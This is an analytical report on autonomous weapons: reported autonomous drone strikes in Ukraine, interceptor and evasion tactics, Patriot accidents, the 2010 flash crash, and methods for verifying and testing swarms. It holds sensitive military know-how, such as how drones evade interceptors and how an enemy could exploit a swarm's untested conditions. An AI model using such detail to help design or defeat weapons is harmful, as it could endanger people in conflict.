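Both armies in Ukraine routinely use "last-mile autonomy". An operator selects a target, and software steers the drone for the last few seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link (Hindustan Times, *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*). Because a person selects the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon system in the usual sense.

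In a report published on 10 June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told *New Scientist* that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front with a "Terminator mode" switched on. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the attack near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Operators later inspected the area with piloted drones and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

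Kyiv has not confirmed the attack. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, also points to reports that someone had programmed the drones in advance, so it is uncertain whether they selected their own targets. Even if Kokhanovskyy's account is correct, it does not suggest that the ten drones coordinated or met any Russian machine that reacted to them.

Investigators recovered physical evidence from a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. About six small fixed-wing Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station 14 km from the front. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found cheap Nvidia minicomputers in the wreckage. The one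 in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so they could read its stored terrain images and the code for the kinds of target it would attack.

Operators had chosen the petrol station, and the software chose what to hit there, probably propane tanks. McAuliffe calls this partial autonomy because people picked the general area. Experts quoted by the *Times* considered the drone fully autonomous, and Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that they believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. McAuliffe and these experts disagree more about the label than about what happened. Propane tanks do not react, and the six drones transmitted nothing, so they could not coordinate by radio.

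Such attacks seem to be spreading. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, says that Ukrainians detect dozens of autonomous Russian Molniya-type drones a day around Zaporizhzhia, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports that Ukraine can send hundreds of its Hornet drones towards an area more than 100 miles away and let software find military vehicles there. Meduza reports that Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets, with no reported deaths so far.

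### Which groups are really swarms

In June 2025, 117 Ukrainian quadcopters flew out of trucks parked near Russian air bases and attacked long-range bombers. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains that people piloted them remotely, and that onboard software took over if the signal failed. People coordinated the attack, although reporters often call any large group of drones a swarm.

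Russia's V2U drone may be a better example. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) cites Ukrainian analysis of captured V2Us that found no equipment for an operator link. The drones appear to select their own targets and to coordinate by recognising visual markings on one another, which jamming would not prevent. Analysts inferred these abilities partly from how the drones behave in flight, so they are less certain than the absence of an operator link.

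*The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that one Ukrainian unit had used software from a company called Swarmer more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. After people had chosen the target area, the drones decided among themselves which should strike and when. The interaction was within one side, and a group of three is small enough for its developer to test most situations it will meet.

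### Drones that hunt drones

Interceptors are a closer example of machines reacting to an enemy's machines. Ukraine uses small drones to shoot down Russia's Shahed attack drones and reconnaissance aircraft, though people have piloted most of these interceptors. *ШI-перехоплення* ("AI interception") (Bohapov, 2026) describes a system that automates 95 per cent of an interception and had passed its first combat trials over the Kharkiv region by June 2026. Another interceptor, the P1-SUN Long, can detect, track and pursue drones autonomously, according to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* (2026). NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) describes more than a dozen AI-driven gun turrets near Kyiv.

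Russia has automated the evasion of interceptors on some aircraft. By October 2024 it had reportedly fitted reconnaissance drones made by the company ZALA with radio detectors that made them evade interceptors automatically, as Militarnyi's *Russians Have Begun to Serially Equip Supercam Drones With Interceptor Evasion Systems* recounts. Ukrainians later found a camera on top of a downed ZALA Z16. When the camera detects an interceptor, the aircraft carries out a programmed manoeuvre without waiting for its operator, according to Militarnyi's *Russians Modify UAVs to Protect Against Ukrainian Interceptor Drones*.

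If a self-steering interceptor chased one of these aircraft, the two machines would react to each other with no person involved. Both kinds of equipment exist, so this may already have happened, but no published account clearly describes it.

From the ground, a Shahed's dive looks the same whether a human operator or a program controls it, so an observer could easily be misled. On 30 April 2026 Beskrestnov reported that Shaheds had begun to manoeuvre when interceptors approached, and suggested that the system used a camera. But OBOZ.UA's *Российские "Шахеды" начали уклоняться от перехватчиков* ("Russian Shaheds have begun to evade interceptors") notes that this concerned Shaheds that Russian operators steer in real time. A Ukrainian officer interviewed in Focus's *Резко падают и убегают* ("They drop sharply and flee") likewise says that extra cameras let the operator see an interceptor coming.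 The officer thinks the outcome still depends mainly on the Ukrainian pilot, who looks for blind spots and approaches from different directions.

A duel between two such machines would be a pursuit of the kind Isaacs studied. It would end with a hit, an escape or an empty battery. The interceptor blows itself up beside its target, so one duel can destroy at most two aircraft, unless the software can call in others.

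The two sides also react to each other by redesigning their drones. Russia has added jammers that disrupt an interceptor's video and, according to Militarnyi's *Russian UAVs Begin Using Net Guns to Counter Interceptor Drones* (2026), has started using net guns. It has also turned to jet-powered drones that reach 600 km/h. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine has 'successfully tested' new interceptor against Russian jet-powered drones, Zelensky says* reports that their use rose about fivefold between June and July 2026, and that Ukraine was still refining an interceptor against them in September.

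Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said in an interview that each side usually counters the other's new technology within weeks or months (summarised in Censor.NET's *Ukraine is already successfully intercepting 'Shahed' drones*). CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* also describes Russia's modification cycle as lasting weeks. People make these changes, so an analyst has some time to study each version before the next one appears.

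### No runaway exchange on record

There is no publicly documented case of opposing autonomous weapons drawing each other into a runaway exchange, in Ukraine or anywhere else.

This is weak evidence that runaway exchanges won't happen. If opposing weapons had met in 1,000 independent encounters without one, we could be 95 per cent confident that they occur in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of encounters. But nobody has published the number of encounters, and it may be close to zero. McAuliffe says that no reliable figures are available even for how many drones have autonomous features, though reports suggest that only a small share of the millions in use do.

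Altmann and Sauer's most dangerous case, in which a false alarm starts a war, also cannot be observed in Ukraine, because Russia and Ukraine are already at war. A drone that fires by mistake near the front is one more attack among thousands, so a runaway exchange there could make a battle worse and still attract little notice. Such an exchange between two states at peace would be obvious, but there have been few opportunities for one to occur.

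### Three Patriot accidents

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries were involved in three accidents with friendly aircraft, two of them fatal. The accidents involved different kinds of interaction.

On 23 March a Patriot shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found several faults:

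- The Patriot's software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles were broad and did not reflect the ones Iraq was likely to have.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working.
- The battery lacked the codes for one of the ways of identifying friendly aircraft.
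- Its communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not compare their picture with that of other units.

The Patriot crew believed that a missile was heading for them and fired. The accident required several separate faults to occur together, much as Perrow would expect. But there was no feedback, because the Tornado did not react to the Patriot before the crew fired. Testers could have found the misclassification by flying a friendly aircraft along the same path with its transponder off.

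The next day, in the incident described earlier between a Patriot battery and an American F-16, one side did react to the other. The battery's radar triggered a warning in the cockpit, and the pilot responded with an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon the first battery had mistaken the Tornado for. If the second battery had detected the missile and fired back, a false identification would have led to an exchange of fire. Instead, the missile destroyed the radar and the incident ended after that one shot.

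On 2 April a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes a false ballistic missile track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference between Patriot radars. Such interference is an interaction between friendly machines, each of which could have passed a test alone. A commander then ordered the launchers made ready for a possible engagement. Because the system was in automatic mode, this allowed it to fire without a further command. It fired at the false track, and the missiles hit the F/A-18.

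The order and the automatic mode would each have been harmless without the other. After the Tornado accident, the Army had told crews to keep their launchers on standby. This precaution depended on everyone knowing what "ready" would do. Anyone who knew the system's settings could have predicted that the order would release a missile if there was a false track on the screen, but not that an aircraft would be in the missile's path.

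### Drone boats that collided

The US Navy has had similar trouble with unarmed prototypes. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, mentions a test in which a drone boat was out of human control for three minutes and capsized a tug, whose captain had to be rescued. Hehir uses the case to argue for stronger rules and does not explain what caused the incident.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that the support boat was towing the drone boat when the drone boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. In another test off California, one drone boat stalled because of a software fault, and a second ran into its side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters attributed the two accidents to human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

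The capsizing therefore seems to have involved a failed connection between programs on a single boat, which also affected the tug. The collision required two failures, since one boat stalled and the second failed to avoid it. Neither accident was a spiral, because the tug and the stalled boat did nothing to make the other vessel speed up. The accidents do show that machines can interact badly without an enemy present, and that programs written by two companies can interact badly within a single machine.

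### The crash of 6 May 2010

A financial market offers a much clearer example of feedback. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official inquiry, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. They had trading records of a kind that military investigators lack.

Share prices were already down that afternoon because of fears about European government debt, and there were fewer offers to buy than usual. The trouble started in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The table gives the main events in New York time.

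| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, and other buyers absorb the first sales |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell the contracts they have built up, and the price falls about 3 per cent in four minutes |
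| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers halt E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling, as prices rise |

The fund's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. This is sensible if other people determine the volume, since a busy market can usually absorb more sales. But the high-frequency traders were rapidly passing contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume without adding any lasting buyers, so the program sold faster.

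If each contract the fund sells changes hands k times within a minute, the program will sell at least 0.09k contracts in the next minute for each one it has just sold. If k is above about 11, the program's own sales make it accelerate, even if no other contracts are traded. This is a simplification, since k varied from moment to moment, but it shows why a test in a market with steady volume would not have revealed the danger. Within the previous 12 months, the company had made a sale at least as large using a mixture of people and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours, while the whole of this one took about 20 minutes.

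The fall spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs stopped trading automatically when prices moved too far, so that people could check what was wrong. Each pause was a reasonable precaution for the firm, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Some orders were then filled at "stub quotes", absurdly low or high prices that dealers had posted only because the rules required them to offer some price. Shares sold for as little as a penny and as much as $100,000. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from the price at 2:40, and the exchanges cancelled them. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00.

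The exchange that runs the E-Mini disputed the emphasis on the fund, replying that the fund's sales were less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by competing for the few remaining buyers. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. His orders may have added to the pressure that day. These accounts disagree about what started the fall, but all involve programs reacting to other programs' orders.

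An automated system can fail quickly without much interaction with other systems. On 1 August 2012, one of eight servers at the American firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders because the firm had left old code on it. Knight lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Testing that server alone could have caught the fault.

### Thousands of smaller jumps

A single crash does not show how often crashes happen. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, looked for smaller crashes in American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011. They counted a crash whenever a share's price moved down at least ten times in a row and lost more than 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds, and counted upward spikes in the same way. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, about 14 per trading day.

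The events shorter than about a second, too quick for a person to react to, followed a different statistical pattern from the longer ones. Johnson and colleagues explain this with a model in which many programs share a small number of strategies. In the model, when prices change too fast for anyone to devise a new strategy, large groups of programs make the same trade at once. Opposing armies would presumably use different software, but a thousand drones running the same program would be an extreme case of such a group. If one drone misread a reflection as an attack, others nearby might too.

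But price data do not identify who traded, so the study cannot show that crowds of programs caused the jumps. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) give a simpler explanation for most of the jumps they examined, attributing them to a type of order that an exchange must fill immediately from its own offers, without looking for better prices elsewhere. When few offers are available, one large order of this kind can use up those near the current price and move the price sharply, so a single trader can cause a jump.

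The frequency of these events is useful for prediction even though their cause is uncertain. Analysts with data on thousands of events can estimate how many to expect next month, though not when the next will occur. Nobody has comparable data for autonomous weapons.

### Bots that undid each other's work

Interactions between programs can also go wrong slowly. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) studied Wikipedia bots, programs that fix links, correct spelling and undo vandalism, using ten years of records from 13 language editions. In the English edition, each bot undid other bots' edits an average of 105 times over the decade, whereas human editors undid one another's about three times each.

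Yasseri, one of the researchers, explains in *Never mind killer robots* (2017) that some pairs of bots undid each other's edits for years without anyone noticing. All the bots were meant to improve the encyclopaedia, and anyone could read their code. But different people ran them, and nobody was responsible for checking how they worked together. If one bot changes a link from A to B and another changes it from B to A, anyone who reads both programs can predict the loop.

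Yasseri argues that a system becomes exponentially less predictable as it grows. The study does not establish this, and the average behaviour of a large group is often easier to predict than that of a small one. Yasseri also argues that bots in the German edition conflicted less than those in the Portuguese edition because of the people who ran them. But the 2017 study found that this difference disappears after accounting for how many edits the bots made.

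*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) repeated the analysis and found that most of these reversals were routine maintenance. When editors rename a page, for instance, one bot may have to replace a link that another bot correctly added years before. Real conflicts between bots were rare. Similarly, an observer who counts how often two swarms of weapons change course in response to each other might mistake normal collision avoidance for the start of a fight.

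### How far the comparison with war holds

The 2010 crash supports the claim that automated systems can interact in a way that nobody intended and that testing each one alone would miss. Its main phase lasted minutes, long enough for some people to notice but too short for them to agree on a response. People would have less time in Altmann and Sauer's scenario of two swarms.

War mostly lacks the kind of safeguard that ended the crash. The exchange could stop everyone from trading E-Minis at the same moment, and five seconds were enough for buyers to return. No authority can halt the weapons of two opposing armies, and if one side paused alone, the other might take advantage. The exchanges could also cancel trades afterwards, but deaths in war are irreversible. Even in markets, cancellation has limits. In 2012, exchanges cancelled only a small part of Knight's trades, and Knight bore the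 loss.

Self-interest also helps markets recover, because traders can profit by buying a sound company's shares when the price falls to a penny. A battle has no normal level of violence that both sides have an interest in returning to, and a commander who sees a sudden rise in enemy fire may reasonably respond by firing more.

A trading program can buy and sell the same contract thousands of times, but weapons run out, and a one-way attack drone can be used only once. The 2010 crash worsened as firms left the market, because fewer buyers remained, whereas a drone that leaves a battle or crashes no longer fires at anyone.

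Whether these limits would stop a spiral in time depends on how many shots each shot provokes. If the average is one half, a mistaken shot leads to two shots in total, on average, and the exchange dies out. If each shot instead provokes two in return, and each side has 100 one-way drones, the sides launch 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 drones in turn, then use up the rest in the eighth and ninth rounds. At one second per round, this takes nine seconds. The supply of drones limits the exchange to 200 attacks, but people would probably have no chance to prevent most of them.

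Range and fuel impose similar limits. The Zaporizhzhia drones flew in a group of about six, so no fault in their software could have caused more than about six explosions before someone launched another wave. People still decide when to launch most weapons, so they can stop before each launch. That protection weakens if a government keeps hundreds of armed drones in the air during a crisis, or lets software launch replacements.

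Physical limits also do not determine what governments do next, a stage that has no equivalent on the stock exchange. If 200 drones destroy each other over a disputed border, people who do not know why the shooting began have to decide whether to continue it.

### What secrecy and selective reporting hide

Almost everything known about the Zaporizhzhia attack comes from wreckage that Ukraine recovered. Some drones failed to explode, and Russia had not encrypted the computer in the one that struck the city. Encryption or a more reliable fuse would have made much of this evidence unavailable. Hindustan Times points out that a drone with last-mile autonomy and one that selects its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in software.

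Small Wars Journal also notes that a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. The armies that use such weapons may therefore not know exactly what happened either. In Kokhanovskyy's account, Ukraine had to send piloted drones to find out what the ten quadcopters had hit.

The sources also have interests that may affect what they report. Kokhanovskyy makes drones, and manufacturers seldom publicise drones that attacked nothing or attacked the wrong target. Kokhanovskyy was also speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Ukraine officially does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a person, so its government has a reason not to confirm the attack. It also has a reason to publicise a Russian drone that killed civilians. Ukraine's defence ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and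 September, but the success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts.

In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had selected their targets autonomously or that they had killed anyone. Writers still disagree about whether the first autonomous attack took place in Libya or Ukraine.

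Interactions between autonomous weapons are even harder to document. Investigators can learn from a drone's wreckage what its program allowed it to do, but usually not what it was reacting to. They would need sensor data from both machines to know that, with clocks synchronized to within a fraction of a second, and opposing armies do not share such data. The investigators of the 2010 crash had timed records of the orders and still needed nearly five months to explain about half an hour of trading. Prosecutors did not charge Sarao until 2015.

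## Proof and testing before deployment

Nobody has data on opposing autonomous weapons fighting each other, so developers have to look for problems before deployment. They can prove that a model of the weapon never does certain things, or run trials and count the failures. They can also install software that identifies an enemy's tactics during a battle. Proofs set limits on how the model can behave, while the other two methods give probabilities. All three work much better on the developer's own weapons than on an enemy's.

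### Checking every state

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model of a system has a given property. One widely used method is model checking, which *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) describes as an exhaustive search of the model's states.

Suppose each drone in a swarm is on patrol, on alert or firing, and follows three rules:

- A drone on patrol goes on alert if its own sensor reports an attack.
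- A drone on patrol also goes on alert if another drone is on alert.
- A drone on alert fires if another drone is on alert too.

With the third rule, the developer wants two drones to agree before either fires, so that one false reading can never cause a shot. A drone tested alone would pass, because it has no other drone to agree with.

Two drones that can each be on patrol, on alert or firing have nine possible combined states. A model checker starts with both on patrol and works out every state that could come next. In one possible sequence, a false reading puts the first drone on alert, and the second goes on alert because the first has. Each then treats the other's alert as confirmation and fires. The checker finds this three-step sequence and shows it to the developer.

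The developer can fix the fault by adding a fourth state, "warned", for a drone that has only heard about an attack from others. A warned drone prepares to fight but does not count as confirmation. Two drones now have 16 combined states. With a single false reading they can reach only five, and neither drone fires in any of those.

The same method could be used to check the settings of a single weapon. The Patriot that shot down an F/A-18 in 2003 fired because its launchers were ready, it was in automatic mode and its screen showed a false track. Those three conditions have only eight combinations, and a checker with an accurate model of the system would have found the dangerous one.

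Swarms are harder to verify because each extra drone multiplies the number of combined states. With four states per drone, ten drones have about a million combinations and fifty have about 10³⁰. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) checked a model of simple robots on a grid of 25 squares. The model had 423 reachable states with one robot and 177,243 with three. The check took 15 seconds for three robots and 197 seconds for five, and did not finish for seven.

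### Proof for a swarm of any size

A developer can sometimes avoid this explosion through parameterised verification, which proves a property for every possible number of drones at once. In the corrected swarm, the number of drones on alert because of their own sensors starts at zero, and only a sensor reading can raise it. A single false reading can therefore raise it only to one. Firing requires two such drones, so one false reading can never cause a drone to fire in a swarm of any size.

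The proof assumes only one false reading. A glint of sunlight could fool two cameras at once, or an enemy could launch two decoys. In either case, the proof would still be correct but would not apply to what had happened.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio automated this kind of reasoning. Their program follows a few robots exactly and records only which states the rest occupy, without counting how many robots are in each. This simplified model includes every behaviour possible for a swarm of any size under the same rules, and perhaps some that no swarm could produce. If a property holds in the model, it holds for swarms of every size. If it fails in the model, the program looks for a cutoff, a swarm size whose result also holds for all larger swarms.

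They applied the program to the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm together. A robot that loses contact with the others turns around, and once it regains contact it turns left or right at random. The property they checked was that every robot would keep regaining contact, however long the swarm ran. The program found a cutoff of three in about nine minutes and showed that the property fails for every swarm of three or more.

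The failure occurs when two robots start by going east and the third goes west. The third finds that it is alone, turns around and follows the others at the same speed, so it never catches up. The proof shows that a larger swarm would not solve the problem, but it assumes that all the robots move at exactly the same speed on a perfect grid. Small differences in speed might let a real robot catch up, or cause others to fall behind.

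In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, the same researchers, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, formally defined a property as emergent if every swarm of at least a certain size has it. They then tested whether robots following another rule, the beta algorithm, would eventually gather into a permanent cluster, and proved that no swarm of 16 or more can be relied on to do so. The result does not cover smaller swarms, because the method finds a sufficient size rather than the smallest one.

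The general problem of parameterised verification is undecidable, meaning that no program can settle every case. *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (Bertrand and Ghorpade, 2026) proves this for algorithms in which any number of machines work through an unlimited series of rounds. It also shows how to translate such problems into a form that existing model checkers accept, so a checker can attempt any of them, although it may never finish.

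The practical limits are tighter. According to *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022), checking detailed probabilistic models had been feasible only for fewer than four robots, and the methods that handled larger swarms left out the robots' physical motion. Those methods could not have found the mills and chaos that the NRL group studied, because both arise from that motion. The procedure in Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* can check probabilities for swarms of any size, but it does not always give an answer. Military examples also tend to be small. For example, *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (2025) covers three drones, controlled from the ground, attacking one target.

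Neural networks add another difficulty because no programmer wrote their rules. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) presents a method for verifying several networks with memory in an uncertain environment. The method can check properties with no time limit, such as whether an agent will always stay in a safe region. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) proposes a way to verify large groups that must reach a goal without colliding, and notes that few earlier studies had attempted verification at that scale. Both methods need access to the networks, and a military will not have access to an enemy's.

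### What 300 clean trials show

Testers can run trials on the weapon itself, so they do not need a model of it. If the weapon fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of 300 independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1 per cent, this is 4.9 per cent. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but cannot claim a much lower rate with the same confidence.

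If a weapon completes a series of trials without failing, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about three divided by the number of trials. A limit of 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and a limit of one in a million encounters takes about three million. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 470 trials in total, instead of 300, to support the 1 per cent limit.

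Suppose a friendly swarm has five configurations and could meet 20 types of enemy weapon in ten environments. That makes 1,000 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 300,000 trials. At ten minutes per trial, this would require 50,000 hours of flying, or nearly six years without a break. Even then, if every combination had a true failure rate of 1 per cent, about 50 of the 1,000 would pass all 300 trials by chance.

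The tester could instead pick a combination at random for each trial. Then 300 trials without a failure are enough to show that the average failure rate is below 1 per cent. But a swarm that always failed in one of the 1,000 combinations, and never in the others, would have a 74 per cent chance of passing all 300. This may be acceptable if combinations occur at random, but an enemy who discovered the bad one would try to create it every time.

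*AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski, 2017) gives similar reasons why autonomous weapons are hard to test. The weapons have too many possible states to search, and testers cannot separate a weapon's behaviour from the environment it reacts to. Ilachinski thought that existing military test methods could not deal with emergent behaviour, and that weapons which learn from experience would need periodic retesting.

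### Simulating rare failures

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of trials, and rare-event methods can reduce the number needed. One of these, importance sampling, makes failures artificially common and then corrects for the change.

Suppose a swarm fires by mistake only when two sensors give false readings in the same encounter, and each does so independently once in 1,000 encounters. An ordinary simulation would produce about one mistake per million runs. The analyst can raise each sensor's error rate to one in ten, so that both fail in one run out of 100 and 10,000 runs produce about 100 mistakes. Each false reading is then 100 times too common, which makes the two together 10,000 times too common, so the analyst counts each mistake as one ten-thousandth of a mistake. The estimate is still one in a million, but it takes 10,000 runs instead of the 100 million that would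 normally be needed to produce 100 mistakes.

Another method, splitting, divides the path to failure into stages. For a battle that starts by accident, the stages might be a false alarm, a first shot and return fire. The analyst saves the simulation whenever it reaches one stage and starts many new runs from there. If one run in 100 reaches the false alarm, and one in 100 gets from each stage to the next, the overall chance is again one in a million. A few thousand runs per stage are enough to estimate it.

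These methods are valid only if the simulator correctly represents how failures happen. In the first example, suppose a glint of sunlight that the simulator omits fools both sensors once in 10,000 encounters. The true rate of mistakes is then about 100 times the estimate, and more runs will not reveal the error. Splitting also requires that real failures pass through the chosen stages. The estimate would miss a battle that began with a misunderstood order instead of a false alarm.

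Rare-event methods would not have corrected the ghost herding in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, because running a faulty model more efficiently still produces the wrong answer.

An enemy's choices do not have fixed probabilities. A failure that occurs once in a million random encounters may occur in every encounter with an enemy who knows how to cause it.

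### Recognising an enemy's tactics

A defender who cannot obtain the enemy's software in advance can try to infer what it does from how the enemy's drones fly. In *Swarm Characteristics Classification Using Neural Networks*, Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2024) trained networks to distinguish four tactics.

| Tactic | How attackers choose targets | Where they steer |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Without communicating, so several may chase the same one | Towards the target's current position |
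| Greedy+ | As above | Towards the point where they should meet the target |
| Auction | By communicating, so that they divide the targets among themselves | Towards the target's current position |
| Auction+ | As above | Towards the point where they should meet the target |

The researchers simulated 4,800 battles between ten attackers and ten defenders, with an equal number of battles for each tactic. The defenders had no weapons and served only to make the attackers manoeuvre. The networks received only the attackers' positions and velocities. After 20 time steps, about 15 per cent of an average battle, they identified the tactic with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

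Accuracy fell to about 80 per cent when the researchers added large random errors, which for velocity were equal to half the typical speed. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved as the swarms grew to 100 on each side. With the errors added, how the attackers chose targets was easier to detect than how they steered, because the choice of target changes their direction more.

The defenders' own movements also affect how accurately a neural network can classify an attacking swarm. Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2025), in *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs*, found that a network trained on one pattern of defender movement did poorly with very different ones. Training on five patterns together raised accuracy above 90 per cent for every pattern except flying straight at the attackers, which gave the attackers little reason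 to turn. A network trained with varying numbers of defenders achieved 75 to 94 per cent accuracy with only two to five defenders.

These odds are for simulated attackers that all use the same tactic and never change it. The researchers looked at data from DARPA's 2017 swarm contest but found only about ten engagements, too few to train or test a network. They also assume that the defender can track every attacker's complete path, which would be difficult with jammed radar.

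The network could misclassify a fifth tactic because it has no output for "none of these". An enemy could also imitate Greedy for the first 20 time steps and then change. Peltier and colleagues suggest that networks that update their classification at every step might detect such a switch. But the defenders would then have less time to respond, and the enemy could switch again.

### Monitors that check the assumptions

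A runtime monitor is a program that checks during operation whether a condition still holds. *STL-GO* (2025) applies monitors to simulated groups of up to 500 surveillance drones to check conditions such as whether all the drones stay a safe distance apart. *Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata* (2025) describes monitors that check whether each drone can still reach the rest of the swarm or a ground station by radio.

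A weapon could use a monitor to compare a battle with the conditions in its tests. If the weapon had been tested against at most 100 attackers, with no more than a certain share of radio messages lost, the monitor could raise an alarm when either limit was exceeded. It could also predict where the attackers should be a second later under each known tactic, and raise an alarm if none of the predictions fitted. This would partly make up for the missing "none of these" answer, though not against an enemy who closely imitated a known tactic.

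A weapon needs a safe response when it meets conditions it wasn't tested in. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a radiation-measuring robot with a separate program that limits its speed and changes its mode of operation according to the radiation level. The obvious response for a weapon is to stop firing, but an enemy who knew this could make a swarm stop by jamming its radios or sending one more drone than the tests covered. If the swarm kept firing, it would be doing so in untested conditions.

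### Leaving the enemy free to act

A proof about a battle requires the rules the enemy's weapons follow, a trial requires an enemy weapon to fly against, and a neural network that recognises tactics requires examples of each one. The developer usually has to substitute guesses for these. An enemy that learns the guesses can change its software so that they no longer match.

One solution is to let the enemy in the model do anything within its physical abilities, which avoids guessing about its software. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) gives a small military example. An unknown number of robots attack a position defended by a cannon and must pass through one of two waypoints. The cannon can block one waypoint at a time with an electromagnetic pulse. It can also fire at either waypoint, destroying at least one robot there.

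On a 2015 laptop, the checker took 2.7 seconds to find a sequence of moves that lets the attackers get through. The cannon blocks waypoint B, so the attackers go to A. The cannon then moves its pulse to A, but too late to stop them from reaching the target, and it never fires a shot. This shows that the cannon's rules permit a successful attack, not that every way of using the cannon would fail. To test a particular defence, the developer would keep the cannon's program fixed and let only the attackers' moves vary.

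When the same kind of check finds no path to failure, the guarantee covers every enemy program that uses only the modelled moves. In a civilian example, Felli and colleagues' checker took 6.7 seconds to prove that no two trains could ever be in a tunnel together, however many trains there were. But the computation needed rises steeply with the number of agent types, and the checker needed about four million calls to its underlying solver for four types of attacking robot.

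The guarantee also depends on the list of moves. If an enemy finds a third route to the cannon's position, the proof no longer applies. The interception bound from game theory similarly fails against a faster attacker.

### Limits on a weapon's own actions

The strongest guarantees concern what a weapon itself does, since the developer controls that. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) tests such a guarantee on eight unarmed quadrotors outdoors. Every half second, each drone calculated a box containing all the places it could be in the next four seconds, given its motion and likely measurement errors. It sent the box to the others by radio. If two boxes overlapped, the drones braked.

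The researchers then ordered all eight drones to the same point at the same height. The drones braked and avoided every collision. The team made only six flights with the whole swarm, and six flights alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent. Most of the confidence therefore has to come from the mathematics, which assumes that messages arrive, although at first only about 60 per cent did.

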